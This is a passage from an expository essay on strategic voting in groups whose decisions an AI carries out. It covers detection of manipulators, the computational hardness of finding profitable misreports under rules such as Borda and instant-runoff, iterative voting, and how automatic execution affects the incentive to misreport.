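Independent evidence can help the AI because member 3 cannot fake it. Suppose reliable records show that member 3 considers D the worst option. The AI can then reject both ballots that would make B win outright, since neither puts D last, and member 3 can achieve no more than a tie. Evidence that rules out some rankings weakens one of the theorem's conditions, just as single-peaked preferences do.

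Economists call a related idea *partial verification*, in which a system can detect lies that are far enough from the truth. Fickinger and colleagues describe their approach as a softer version, because a demonstrator can still mislead the system but loses something by doing so. They suggest that Tay would have avoided its problems by learning from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences for whoever writes them.

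Keeping the evidence independent is difficult. If members learn that the AI studies their purchases or messages, they can change what they buy and write to influence the decision, just as they might vote strategically. Evidence is more reliable if it predates the voting rule, comes from someone with no stake in the result, or if faking it would leave the member worse off even after getting the result they wanted. Collecting it may also require more surveillance than members would accept.

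### Detecting possible manipulators from past votes

A group could also search its voting records for signs of manipulation. Dey and colleagues call a voter a *possible manipulator* if their ballot could have been a lie that got them a better result. This means there is some other ranking that places the actual winner above the option that would have won if the voter had submitted that ranking instead.

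This test flags only member 3 when applied to the five-member vote after member 3's misreport. If member 3 had submitted B, A, C, D, A would have won, and someone with that ranking prefers B to A. No such explanation exists for the other four ballots. If everyone had voted sincerely, the test would have flagged nobody.

The test cannot prove that member 3 lied because, as Dey and colleagues acknowledge, a voter can always claim to have been honest. They propose looking at many past votes, since repeated flags would be suggestive evidence. A computer can run the test quickly for the Borda rule, even on a group of suspects, but for instant-runoff voting the problem is NP-hard even with a single suspect.

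Dey and colleagues mention two sports scandals in which manipulation was easier to establish than it is in voting. Officials disqualified badminton teams for deliberately losing at the 2012 Olympics, and football authorities changed their rules after a match between West Germany and Austria at the 1982 World Cup. People could watch the players in both cases, but a ballot doesn't show a voter's intentions in the same way.

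Past votes are most informative if members cast them without expecting anyone to check. Once members know about the test, they can choose misreports that resemble their earlier ballots, or establish a false pattern in votes they care little about. If there were penalties, a member who sincerely ranks the options B, C, D, A would also risk punishment for an honest ballot, and might start to misreport to look honest.

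## The view that profitable misreports are too hard to compute

A group could also leave the reward for misreporting in place and rely on members being unable to work out which false ballot would benefit them. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed this in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, arguing that a profitable manipulation does no harm if nobody can find it. They compared voting with cryptography, where a message should be easy for authorised readers to decipher and very hard for everyone else. Likewise, a computer should be able to count the ballots quickly but need far too long to find a profitable misreport.

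The proposal does not depend on secret ballots, because Bartholdi and colleagues assume that the manipulator already knows how everyone else will vote. Members seldom know that much, but a safeguard that works against a fully informed member also works against members who know less.

### The manipulation problem

The *manipulation problem* is to decide whether a member, given everyone else's ballots, can cast a ballot that makes a particular option win. A member can find out whether misreporting would help them by solving this problem for each option they prefer to the one that would win if they voted sincerely. With m options, there are at most m−1 of these to check, so a fast method for solving the manipulation problem also gives the member a fast way to find out whether any misreport would help.

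Trying every ballot works only when there are few options. Ten options have about 3.6 million possible rankings, and twenty have about 2.4 billion billion. Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. Below, a rule is "easy" to manipulate if a fast method always answers the question correctly, and "hard" if the question is NP-hard. Under any practical rule, a member can quickly check a proposed ballot by adding it to the others and counting, so the difficulty is in finding a ballot that works.

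### The greedy method

Bartholdi and colleagues first showed that many familiar rules are easy. Their method fills in the ballot from the top and never revises a choice:

1. Put X first.
2. For the next place, look for any remaining option that can go there without stopping X from winning, and put it there.
3. Repeat step 2 until the ballot is full. If at some place no remaining option fits, X cannot win.

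Under plurality voting only the first place counts, so only step 1 is needed. The Borda rule also requires the later steps. In the five-member example, the other four ballots give A 10 points, B 8, C 6 and D none, and member 3 wants B to win. Putting B first raises it to 11. Second place is worth 2 points, which would take A to 12, so C goes there instead and reaches only 8. Third place is worth 1 point, which would bring A level with B at 11, so D goes there and A goes last, staying at 10. The resulting ballot is B, C, D, A, the misreport that made B win.

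The method also shows when no ballot would work. Suppose member 3 wanted C to win. Putting C first would give it 9 points, and D could go second. But third place would bring A to 11 points or B to 9, a tie with C, so no ballot makes C the outright winner. With twenty options, the method needs at most 190 such checks.

Although the method never changes a placement, it finds a ballot that makes X win whenever one exists, provided the rule meets two conditions: the option with the highest score wins, and an option's score never falls when a ballot ranks it above additional options. Suppose the method gets stuck even though some ballot, the solution, makes X win. Let U be the unplaced option that the solution ranks highest. If U took the next free place, it would stand above only the other unplaced options, and the solution also ranks it above all of those. U's score would therefore be no higher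 than under the solution, while X's would be no lower, because X is in first place. Since X beats U under the solution, X would also beat U here, so the method could have placed U and was not stuck.

The same proof covers two rules based on head-to-head votes. *Copeland's rule* scores each option by its head-to-head wins minus its losses, and *maximin* scores it by the number of members who support it in its worst head-to-head vote. A weighted sum of scores is also easy to manipulate. Bartholdi and colleagues give the example of adding a third of the Borda score, a fifth of the Copeland score and two sevenths of the maximin score.

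### Why the method fails for second-order Copeland

The rule that Bartholdi and colleagues proved hard to manipulate is a form of Copeland's rule with a tie-break that chess federations use. If several options tie for the highest Copeland score, the winner is the one whose defeated opponents have the highest total Copeland score. This *second-order Copeland* rule is quick to compute, treats all members alike and always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one.

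Step 2 of the greedy method relies on the member knowing an option's score once they know which options rank below it. Under second-order Copeland, the order of those lower options also matters, because it can change which of them beat which others, and so change the tie-break scores of the options that defeat them.

The hardness proof turns this interaction into a logic puzzle. Suppose X and several rivals have equal Copeland scores, and each rival is three points behind X on the tie-break. Rival Y has defeated P, Q and R. Each of these three is tied with a partner in a head-to-head vote, so the manipulator's ballot decides all three contests. If P, Q and R all win, Y gains three points and draws level with X. To prevent this, the manipulator must rank at least one of them below its partner. But another rival may have defeated that partner, and that rival then gains a point on the tie-break.

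For each rival, therefore, at least one of three contests must go a particular way. Deciding whether one set of choices can meet all these conditions is a version of *satisfiability*, a standard NP-hard problem. With 30 undecided pairs, there are more than a billion combinations. A fast method for manipulating this rule would also solve satisfiability. The proof also shows that, with one round left in an all-play-all chess tournament, it can be hard to decide whether any set of results would let a given player win.

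### Why it fails for instant-runoff voting

Under instant-runoff voting, even step 1 can be a mistake. Suppose eleven members choose among X, Y and Z, and a tie for last place eliminates the option later in the alphabet. Four members rank X first, three rank Y, X, Z and three rank Z, Y, X. The eleventh member wants X to win. If this member ranks X first, X has five first places and the others have three each. Z drops out, its ballots pass to Y, and Y wins by six to five. If the member ranks Z first instead, Y drops out, its ballots pass to X, and X beats Z, a weaker opponent than Y, by seven to four.

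Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that planning such rescues is NP-hard, even for a single manipulator who knows every other ballot. Their proof uses a puzzle in which you are given a list of triples of numbers and must decide whether some of them together include every number exactly once. For the numbers 1 to 6, the triples {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} are a solution. No known method is fast for every long list.

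The constructed election has a pair of weak options for each triple, and the manipulator's ballot decides which of the two drops out first. If the manipulator chooses the triple, extra ballots go to the three options that stand for its numbers. Otherwise, extra ballots go to a reserve option. X wins only if all the number options and the reserve option outlast X's main rival. The number options all outlast the rival only if the chosen triples cover every number, and the reserve option does so only if the manipulator chooses few triples. Both conditions can be met only if the covering puzzle has a solution.

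This result attracted attention because instant-runoff voting was already widely used. Walsh's *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (2010) lists elections to the Australian House of Representatives and the Academy Awards among its uses, and quotes Bartholdi and Orlin, who called the rule "apparently unique" among those in use for its resistance to manipulation.

Although the problem is hard, the manipulator does not have to try every ranking. *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, gives a method that simulates the count and splits into two cases only when the manipulator could save the option about to be eliminated. Once the ballot saves an option, it stays with that option until the option is eliminated, which slows the growth in the number of cases. The work grows roughly in proportion to 1.62 to the power m, where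 m is the number of options. That factor is about 123 for ten options and about 15,000 for twenty, which a computer can easily handle, but it passes a trillion at around 58 options.

### Coalitions and weighted votes

Several members who want the same option can coordinate their ballots, which gives them more power but makes the calculation harder. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* reports that under the Borda rule, profitable misreports are easy for one manipulator to compute but hard for two. The chapter credits the proof to two papers from 2011.

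The hard part is dividing the points among X's rivals. Both colluders put X first, and each must then give one rival 0 points, another 1, and so on up to m−2. Each rival can receive only a limited number of points before it catches X. If there are three rivals and each can receive two more points, the colluders succeed by ranking them in opposite orders, so that every rival gets two. If they cast identical ballots, one rival gets four and X loses. With many rivals and different limits, no known fast method always finds a pair of ballots that works.

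All the hardness results so far depend on the number of options growing. If that number stays fixed, one manipulator can try every ranking. A coalition whose members have equal votes can also check every possibility, because only the number of colluders casting each ballot matters, not which ones cast it. Ten colluders and three options give 3,003 combinations.

Unequal votes remove this shortcut, and they are common where votes depend on shareholdings or tokens. Under the *veto rule*, each member votes against one option, and the option with the fewest vetoes wins. Suppose the other members' vetoes have a total weight of 99, all against X. A coalition with a total weight of 200 wants X to win, so it must put at least 100 on each of the other two options, Y and Z. If its members have weights of 70, 50, 40, 30 and 10, they can split into 70 + 30 and 50 + 40 + 10. If the weights are 90, 60,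 30 and 20, the closest split is 110 to 90, so X loses.

Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is the *partition problem*, which is NP-hard, so manipulating the veto rule is hard even with only three options. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, shows that, conversely, a program that splits numbers as evenly as possible can find the coalition's ballots. This hardness is comparatively weak, because a computer can solve the partition problem quickly by listing the totals it can reach, unless the weights are enormous. The theorem therefore gives no protection against a coalition whose weights run to a few thousand votes.

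Conitzer and colleagues found the exact number of options at which several rules become hard for weighted coalitions to manipulate. They also found that stopping an option from winning is often much easier than making one win. Under the Borda rule, for example, a coalition that wants to block an option H can try each other option in turn, with every colluder ranking that option first and H last. If none of these attempts works, the coalition cannot block H.

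The table combines their results with later ones from *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. In the columns for equal votes, the number of options can grow without limit. In the weighted columns, that number is fixed, but the coalition and its weights can grow.

| Rule | One manipulator, equal votes | Coalition, equal votes | Weighted coalition, making X win | Weighted coalition, blocking H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
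| Plurality | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Knockout of head-to-head votes | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Veto | Easy | Easy | Hard from 3 options | Easy |
| Borda | Easy | Hard | Hard from 3 options | Easy |
| Copeland | Easy | Hard | Hard from 4 options | Easy |
| Maximin | Easy | Hard | Hard from 4 options | Easy |
| Instant-runoff | Hard | Hard | Hard from 3 options | Hard from 3 options |
| Nanson | Hard | Hard | Hard from 4 options | Hard from 4 options |
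| Ranked pairs | Hard | Hard | Hard from 5 options | Easy up to 3, unsettled in the chapter from 4 |

*Nanson's rule* counts Borda scores, removes every option with a below-average score, and repeats the count with the rest. *Ranked pairs* takes the head-to-head results from the largest victory to the smallest, skips any that contradict earlier ones, and picks the top option in the resulting ranking.

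A single Borda count is easy for one manipulator, but Nanson's rule is much harder because it eliminates options repeatedly. A group can also use elimination to make manipulation harder by adding a preliminary round in which options meet in pairs and only the winner of each pair goes on to the main vote. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2003 that this makes many common rules NP-hard for one manipulator. If the group draws the pairs only after members have voted, the manipulator's problem moves into a class that theorists consider harder still. The drawback is that the preliminary round may eliminate an option that would have won the main vote.

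Small details of a rule can also affect how hard it is to manipulate. Under the Borda rule, a single manipulator's problem is easy if the group breaks ties by picking at random among the tied options, but NP-hard if it picks the tied option ranked highest on a randomly drawn ballot. The entries for Copeland's rule also depend on how many points an option gets for a drawn head-to-head vote.

### How uncertainty can act like weights

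A single member with an ordinary vote may face the same calculation as a weighted coalition if they do not know how the others will vote. In a version of the veto example where everyone has one vote, the manipulator knows that 99 members will vote against X. Another 200 members belong to five blocks of 70, 50, 40, 30 and 10. Each block will vote as one, perhaps because its members follow the same adviser, but the manipulator has no idea how any block will vote.

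Each block now acts like one voter with a large weight. Before the manipulator's own vote, X has a chance of winning only if the blocks can split 100 to 100 between Y and Z, so finding out whether X has any chance means solving the partition problem. Conitzer and colleagues prove that if a rule is hard for weighted coalitions to manipulate when they know all the other votes, then estimating an option's chance of winning under that rule is hard when votes are uncertain. For instant-runoff voting, Borda and veto, the hardness result also holds for a lone manipulator with an equal vote and only three options.

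In their proof for those rules, the blocks are so large that the manipulator's ballot cannot change the result. One could object that the proof shows only that the odds are hard to calculate, while the best ballot might still be obvious. Conitzer and colleagues reply that a member may have to choose between a ballot that guarantees an acceptable option and one that gambles on their favourite. That member cannot choose well without knowing the odds. The objection still holds for a member with no safe alternative, who can simply take the gamble.

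Uncertainty can also make manipulation hard where weights alone do not. Under approval voting, a weighted coalition that wants X to win and knows the other ballots should approve only X, but calculating X's chance of winning when the other ballots are uncertain is NP-hard. Dey (2016), in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, likewise finds that incomplete information about the other ballots makes manipulation intractable under many common rules.

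### What the theorems promise

These results are about the worst case. If NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as is usually assumed, any method that always answers the manipulation problem correctly must be slow on some profiles. Such profiles keep appearing as the number of options grows or, for weighted coalitions, as the coalition and its weights grow. The theorems do not establish that hard profiles are common, or that any particular vote produces one.

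Hardness results also do not rule out a method that is fast and usually right. A manipulator needs only one ballot that works in the current vote, and does not have to solve every possible election or prove that no useful misreport exists when the search fails. Bartholdi and colleagues conceded that effective shortcuts would weaken the practical value of their idea, and that real elections might be too small, or people's preferences too regular, for the hard cases to arise. Walsh's later experiments supported that concern.

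Defenders of this view also had a fair reply, which is that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a worst-case result too. It proves only that a voter can gain by misreporting in some profile. Anyone who dismisses computational hardness because hard profiles may be rare should, by the same standard, ask how often profitable misreports arise.

The theorems give a small group no protection against profitable misreports under any of these rules. The five members choosing among A, B, C and D each have 24 possible ballots, and a member who knows the other four ballots can test all 24 by hand. The theorems could matter only if the AI offered the group dozens of plans to rank, if votes carried very large and unequal weights, or if members had to guess the votes of large blocks of other members.

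## The view that strategic voting is tolerable or even useful

A small group cannot count on profitable misreports being too hard to compute, and every rule that removes the incentive to misreport has drawbacks. Some theorists conclude that the group should tolerate strategic voting. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) argues that democrats have no general reason to fear strategic voting, and that it encourages people to learn about their fellow voters. Other researchers have found that, in some settings, a group gets a better result when every member votes strategically than when everyone votes sincerely.

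### Compromise and dishonesty

Dowding and van Hees reject the old complaint that strategic voters are dishonest. When critics told Borda that people could manipulate his rule, he replied that he had meant it only for honest men. Dowding and van Hees point to the 2000 US presidential election, in which some people whose favourite was Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore because Nader had no real chance and they preferred Gore to George W. Bush. These voters wanted Gore to win, so voting for him was no more dishonest than buying beer because you can't afford champagne.

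Dowding and van Hees call a manipulation *sincere* if the member moves the option they are trying to elect to the top of the ballot and leaves the others in their true order. The ballot still misreports the member's preferences, but the member openly supports the result they are aiming for. Member 3's manipulation under the Borda rule is not sincere, because that ballot misstated the order of the options below B.

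Under some voting rules, insincere manipulation is never necessary. Dowding and van Hees prove that these are the *top-monotone* rules, under which a winning option X still wins if some members change their ballots to put X first. Suppose a member makes X win under such a rule by submitting a false ballot. X would also win if the member sincerely manipulated the vote by submitting their true ranking with X moved to the top. Plurality voting is top-monotone because a member who switches to X only adds to X's total. The Borda rule is not, since B won with member 3's ballot B, C, D, A and lost with B, A, C, D. Instant-runoff voting isn't either, since in the eleven-member example the last member could make X win only by ranking Z first.

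Small details of a voting rule can bring back insincere voting. In one of Dowding and van Hees's examples, the status quo X stays in place unless some option has more first places than every other. Two of four members rank Z first, one ranks Y first, and the fourth ranks X first, Y second and Z third. Z wins if everyone votes sincerely. If the fourth member votes for Y instead of X, Y and Z tie and X stays. An AI that keeps its current settings after a tied vote would create the same opportunity to gain by voting insincerely.

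This defence addresses the charge of lying, but it does little to show whether the group gets a good result. A group that chose plurality voting for this reason would also accept its faults. In the lunch example, salad won under plurality voting even though five of the nine voters ranked it last.

### Strength of feeling

Rankings leave out how strongly members feel, and strategic voting can restore some of that information. Dowding and van Hees suggest that Nader supporters who voted for Gore revealed how much they disliked Bush.

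Suppose 100 members hold a plurality vote. Forty want W, 35 want S, and 25 rank the options F, S, W. Everyone values their favourite at 1 and the other options at 0, except that F's supporters give S some value in between. F's supporters think a vote for S is three times as likely to be pivotal against W as a vote for F. An F supporter then does better to vote for S if they value S at more than a third.

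If 15 of the 25 value S at 0.8 and the other ten value it at 0.05, the 15 switch to S and it wins by 50 votes to 40. If only four value S at 0.8 and the other 21 value it at 0.05, only the four switch, so S gets 39 votes and W wins. The voters' rankings are the same in both cases, but the option with the higher total value wins each time, by 47.5 to 40 in the first case and 40 to 39.25 in the second. Sincere voting would have elected W in both. Dowding and van Hees also cite simulations by Aki Lehtinen in which strategic voting under some well-known rules gave voters a higher average benefit over a series of decisions.

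The ballots carry this information only because F's supporters give something up when they switch. Member 3 knew the other ballots and risked nothing, so the same misreport would have been worthwhile even if member 3 had preferred B to A only slightly. A switch to S also shows only how a member compares S with F and W, not whether the decision matters more to that member than to others.

### How iterative voting works

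In *iterative voting*, members cast their ballots and see a provisional winner. One member at a time may then change their ballot, and everyone sees the new count. The vote ends when nobody wants to make another change. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no member can get a better result by changing only their own ballot. *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2016) compares the process to a Doodle poll, where people can log in at any time and change their answers.

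Most of the research assumes that members change a ballot only if this immediately improves the provisional result for them, and that they don't consider how others will respond.

Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, give an example with nine members and plurality voting. Three members rank the options X > Z > Y, two rank them Y > Z > X, one Y > X > Z, and three Z > Y > X. Ties go to the option earlier in the alphabet.

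| Change | X | Y | Z | Provisional winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: all ballots are sincere | 3 | 3 | 3 | X |
| A member who ranks Y, Z, X switches to Z | 3 | 2 | 4 | Z |
| The member who ranks Y, X, Z switches to X | 4 | 1 | 4 | X |
| The other member who ranks Y, Z, X switches to Z | 4 | 0 | 5 | Z |

Nobody can now improve the result, so Z wins. If a member with the ranking Z, Y, X had moved first and switched to Y, Y would have won and the process would have stopped there. If a first choice is worth 2 points to a member, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0, then X is worth 7 points to the group, Y 9 and Z 11, so either ending is better for the group than the sincere result, X.

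The order of moves decides between Y and Z, so whoever controls that order can influence the outcome. Kavner and Xia mention a website whose virtual assistant recommends when users should update their votes.

### Whether the changes ever stop

Under plurality voting with a fixed tie-break, members eventually stop changing their votes if they switch only to an option that then wins. Meir and colleagues prove this for any order of moves. If the group breaks ties at random, the changes can continue forever in some orders. Kavner and Xia note that the guarantee can also fail if several members change their ballots at once or if votes have unequal weights, as they do in token-based groups like Botto. Among rules that give points for each position on a ballot, only plurality and veto guarantee that the changes stop, so the Borda rule does not.

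In *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules*, Koolyk, Strangway and colleagues examined six other rules, including instant-runoff voting, and found that none guarantees that members will stop changing their votes. In one of their instant-runoff examples, the votes of a four-member group repeat in a cycle. Member 3 always votes C, D, B, A and member 4 always votes D, A, B, C. If options tie for last place, the rule removes the one later in the alphabet. The first row shows the true rankings of members 1 and 2.

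| Member 1's ballot | Member 2's ballot | Winner | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, B, A, C | A, C, B, D | D | Member 2 prefers C |
| D, B, A, C | C, A, B, D | C | Member 1 prefers B |
| B, D, A, C | C, A, B, D | B | Member 2 prefers A |
| B, D, A, C | A, C, B, D | A | Member 1 prefers D and returns to the first row |

Such cycles seem to be rare. Koolyk and colleagues ran millions of simulations with ten voters and four options and did not detect one, although they cut off nearly 6,000 runs that had no result after 10,000 steps. In about 78% of the preference profiles they sampled, nobody had a reason to change a sincere ballot. A group could also set a deadline, but if its members were in a cycle, the last one to change their ballot before the deadline would get their way.

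### Whether the final winner is a good one

In *How Bad Is Selfish Voting?*, Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013) asked how much worse the winner can be when members vote strategically than when they vote sincerely. They assumed that members start with sincere ballots and then make whichever change gives them the best immediate result, and they measured an option's quality by its score on the sincere ballots.

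When members start with sincere plurality votes and then change them strategically, the final winner is the sincere first choice of at most one fewer member than the sincere winner. Every change moves a vote to an option that then takes the lead, so an option that begins two votes behind can never win. Under the veto rule with three options, the final winner's sincere score is also at most one point lower. With four or more options, the sincere winner's score can exceed the final winner's by a factor that grows with the number of options. The Borda rule is worse, because the factor can grow with the number of members.

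The sincere start is essential. If everyone instead begins by voting for an option they all hate, no single member can change the result, so the group is already at an equilibrium.

First places are also a narrow measure of quality. Kavner and Xia instead gave each member a fixed benefit for getting their first choice, their second choice and so on, and found that the worst-case loss under plurality voting grows in proportion to the number of members. Their construction works with 32 members:

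- 11 rank the options X, Z, Y
- 11 rank them Y, X, Z
- 4 rank them Z, X, Y
- 6 rank them Z, Y, X

X and Y tie with 11 first places each, and X wins the tie-break. Z's supporters then switch to whichever of the two leaders they prefer, until Y wins. If each voter gets a benefit of 2 from their first choice, 1 from their second and 0 from their last, the group has moved from X, worth 37 points, to Y, worth 28. Y beats X by 17 to 15 head-to-head, but X has the higher total because X's supporters rank Y last, while most of Y's supporters rank X second.

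In the average case, however, Kavner and Xia prove that iterative plurality voting raises the expected total benefit, whatever the order of moves, if every ranking is equally likely and members' rankings are independent. The gain comes from close contests between two options, where members who backed other options choose between the two leaders and the head-to-head winner prevails. With n members, the chance of such a contest is roughly proportional to 1/√n, and the expected gain when one occurs is roughly proportional to √n. The expected total gain therefore stays about constant as the group grows, and the average gain per member becomes tiny.

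Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, concede that uniformly random preferences are implausible. They studied large groups with three options in which only four of the six rankings occur. The rankings X > Y > Z and Y > Z > X are equally likely, and the remaining members all rank Z first and split evenly between X and Y for second place. When the number of members is even, iterative voting raises the average benefit if each of the first two rankings has a probability between a third and 40%, and lowers it if that probability is between 40% and a half. When the number is odd, iterative voting always raises the average benefit. They describe experiments with human voters as inconclusive.

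Like random dictatorship, iterative plurality voting can miss a compromise that everyone ranks second. If ten members split evenly among five favourites and share a second choice, that choice starts two votes behind and can never win, although eight of the ten prefer it to the winner. Instant-runoff voting did better in the simulations by Koolyk and colleagues, where later changes of vote often produced a winner with a higher Borda score on the true rankings. Under maximin, the winner's Borda score fell more often than not.

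### Unequal skill

Satterthwaite objected in his 1973 doctoral thesis that strategic voting gives more power to members who understand it. Dowding and van Hees accept this but blame unequal information. They argue that the chance to vote strategically encourages people to learn how the rule works and what others want, and that a democracy needs voters who know both. They also deny that Nader's supporters had an unfair advantage, since each had one vote and was free to cast it for Gore. Satterthwaite thought studying other people's preferences wasted effort, whereas Dowding and van Hees regard it as part of deliberation.

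Dowding and van Hees's reply is more convincing for some voting rules than for others. Surugue and Destercke (2026) point out in *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* that a member under plurality voting needs to know only the current scores to vote strategically, and a public running count gives these to everyone. Under the Borda rule, a member must also work out which false ranking to submit. Members have different amounts of time and money for this, and unequal access to AI assistants could widen the gap. An incentive to learn does not help members who lack the time or money to act on it. Dowding and van Hees concede that the resulting inequality may sometimes be very large.

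Members may also hide their preferences from one another to avoid being outmanoeuvred. Dowding and van Hees observe that this can happen even with two options, for example when one side pretends that the other is safely ahead so that the other side's supporters stay at home. A strategy-proof rule would therefore not end all deception.

### Ballots as evidence of what members want

Satterthwaite also worried that strategic votes make politicians' records misleading. Dowding and van Hees answer that constituents mainly need to know how their representative voted, and that historians can recover politicians' real views from speeches and letters.

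This answer is reasonable if a ballot's only purpose is to settle one decision, but much weaker if an AI also uses the ballots to learn members' preferences for later choices. The AI would infer from member 3's ballot (B, C, D, A) that member 3 prefers D to A. If B and C were unavailable next time, it would count member 3 as a supporter of D, which all five members consider the worst option.

Sincere manipulation misleads an AI as well, since a system trained on the 2000 ballots would mistake some Nader supporters for people whose favourite was Gore. The final ballots of an iterative vote can be even less informative. In the nine-member example, Y finished with no votes although three members ranked it first. A group could ask members about their preferences separately from the vote, but members who knew the AI would act on their answers would have the usual reasons to misreport.

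### Members who share a goal

Members who want the same thing may disagree only because they have seen different evidence. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if each member independently has a better than even chance of being right and votes on their own judgment, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, explain how Austen-Smith and Banks challenged this in 1996. A vote changes the result only when the other votes are tied, so a strategic member considers what a tie would imply about the evidence. This may lead them to vote against their own evidence, even though a majority vote between two options gives them no reason to misstate their preferences.

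For example, suppose five members vote on whether an AI should carry out a plan that is equally likely to be safe or harmful. Each member runs a separate check, which gives a warning 60% of the time if the plan is harmful and 10% if it is safe. If everyone votes according to their own check, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

A member whose check gave no warning affects the outcome only if the other four split evenly, which means that two of them received warnings. With two warnings and three clear checks, the plan is about three times as likely to be harmful as safe, so this member does better by voting against it. If all five reason this way, the group rejects every plan and is right only half the time.

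Strategic members can avoid this if they coordinate. If one member always votes against the plan and the other four follow their checks, the group is right about 88% of the time, and no member can improve on this by voting differently. In the late 1990s, Feddersen and Pesendorfer, among others, studied when strategic voters still reach a correct decision. Han and colleagues cite a 2023 result that members with shared preferences always have an approximately stable way of voting that leads to the choice they would make if fully informed. Their paper extends this to large groups with an opposed minority, as long as no coalition above a certain size can coordinate.

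Members who share a goal can also tell one another what they found. If the five pooled their checks and rejected any plan with at least two warnings, they would decide correctly about 92% of the time.

### When the first count is final

The results on iterative voting apply only if members can change their ballots after seeing a count. In the nine-member example, the AI might instead act on the first count. One member with the ranking Y, Z, X anticipates the problem and votes for Z, while one with the ranking Z, Y, X votes for Y. The switches cancel out, so all three options tie again and the AI carries out X, which both members rank last. Either of them could have prevented this in another round.

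Learning from past deception also requires another vote. Dowding and van Hees suggest that Bush supporters' help for Nader in 2000 probably made Nader's natural supporters keener to vote for John Kerry in 2004. Botto's members can learn in the same way because they vote every week, but a group making one irreversible decision cannot.

The argument about strength of feeling depends less on revision. Members need to know roughly which options can win, and a poll before the vote could provide that information, although they might misreport in the poll too. The moral defence of sincere manipulation does not depend on revision, because it concerns what the voter is trying to achieve.

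Automatic execution is compatible with iterative voting if the AI acts only on the last count. Members could revise their ballots for a week before the AI acts, though this would help little if they all waited until the final minute to reveal how they intended to vote. Delays and second votes after the count are a separate safeguard.

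## Whether high stakes and automatic execution raise the incentive to misreport

When an AI acts on the final count, members have no later chance to undo a misreport that worked. That certainty can make misreporting more tempting, and so can high stakes, but neither has this effect on a member who cares only about the result and for whom misreporting has no other downside. Automatic execution, however, also removes some motives for misreporting that arise when people carry out the decision.

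### When a misreport pays

Suppose a member is choosing between a sincere ballot and one misreport, and can only estimate how the others will vote. Usually both ballots lead to the same winner, but sometimes the misreport gives the member a better result and sometimes a worse one. The expected gain from misreporting is the chance of a better result multiplied by how much better it is, and the expected loss is the chance of a worse result multiplied by how much worse it is.

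Let e be the chance that the winning option takes effect. Let c be the cost of misreporting, which includes the effort of finding the right ballot, any dislike of lying and the risk to the member's reputation. If the option never takes effect, the member has still paid c. Misreporting therefore pays when

e × (expected gain − expected loss) > c.

For example, a 10% chance of gaining 100 has an expected value of 10, and a 2% chance of losing 300 has an expected value of −6, so the net expected gain is 4. The table shows how this result changes with e or the stakes.

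| Stakes | e | e × (gain − loss) | Does it pay if c = 0? | Does it pay if c = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 1 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| As in the example | 0.5 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Ten times higher | 0.5 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Ten times higher | 0.05 | 2 | Yes | No |
| A backfire costs 600 instead of 300 | 1 | −2 | No | No |

If c is zero, multiplying the difference by e cannot change its sign, so the better ballot is the same at every e above zero. Raising all the stakes in proportion doesn't change the choice either. Kawai and Watanabe (2010), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, rely on the same property in their model of plurality elections. Their strategic voter weighs each pair of candidates by the chance that one extra vote would decide between them, and dividing all those chances by a million does not change the best vote.

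With c at 3, the member in the example breaks even when e is 75%. If the stakes are ten times higher, the break-even point falls to 7.5%, so the member would misreport even in an advisory vote that officials usually ignore. Automatic execution therefore makes the most difference when the stakes are moderate, because when they are very high, most of the incentive exists even if the vote is only advisory.

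High stakes can also favour honesty when they raise the possible loss from misreporting more than the possible gain. If one of the options is a catastrophe, a misreport that backfires may do much more harm while the possible gain stays the same, as in the last row.

### Members who do not simply weigh the odds

The formula assumes that members multiply values by probabilities. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, prove a similar result from the weaker assumption that people care only about outcomes and always prefer a gamble that shifts probability from worse outcomes to better ones. Their proof covers a choice between two definite results, which is what a member faces after learning how everyone else will vote.

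Certainty that the vote will be carried out may still matter to a member whose misreport is a gamble. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. Most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, although this is the same choice with every probability divided by four. A member with these tastes might cast a safe, sincere ballot if the AI is sure to act, but gamble on a misreport if an official will probably ignore the vote.

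Other members may be unable to put a single number on the chance of a backfire. Surugue and Destercke include a cautious rule under which such voters switch only if they expect no loss under any probability they consider possible, and a gain under at least one. If the chance of a backfire in the example could be anything from 1% to 5%, the expected result of misreporting ranges from a gain of 7 to a loss of 5, so a cautious member votes sincerely. Halving e halves both figures, so the decision stays the same.

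### What changes when no person carries out the result

Organisations already carry out most of their binding votes, so automatic execution may add little certainty. If it raises e from 90% to 100% and c is 3, it changes the choice only for members whose expected gain exceeds their expected loss by 3 to about 3.33.

Losing the human check can matter more. An official may refuse to carry out an obvious disaster, which protects members whose misreports go wrong. Suppose an official carries out 90% of ordinary results but only a third of disastrous ones. In the example, the expected gain falls from 10 to 9 and the expected loss from 6 to 2, so misreporting is worth 7 before subtracting c, compared with 4 under automatic execution. A member with a c of 5 would misreport when the official carries out the result and vote sincerely when the AI does.

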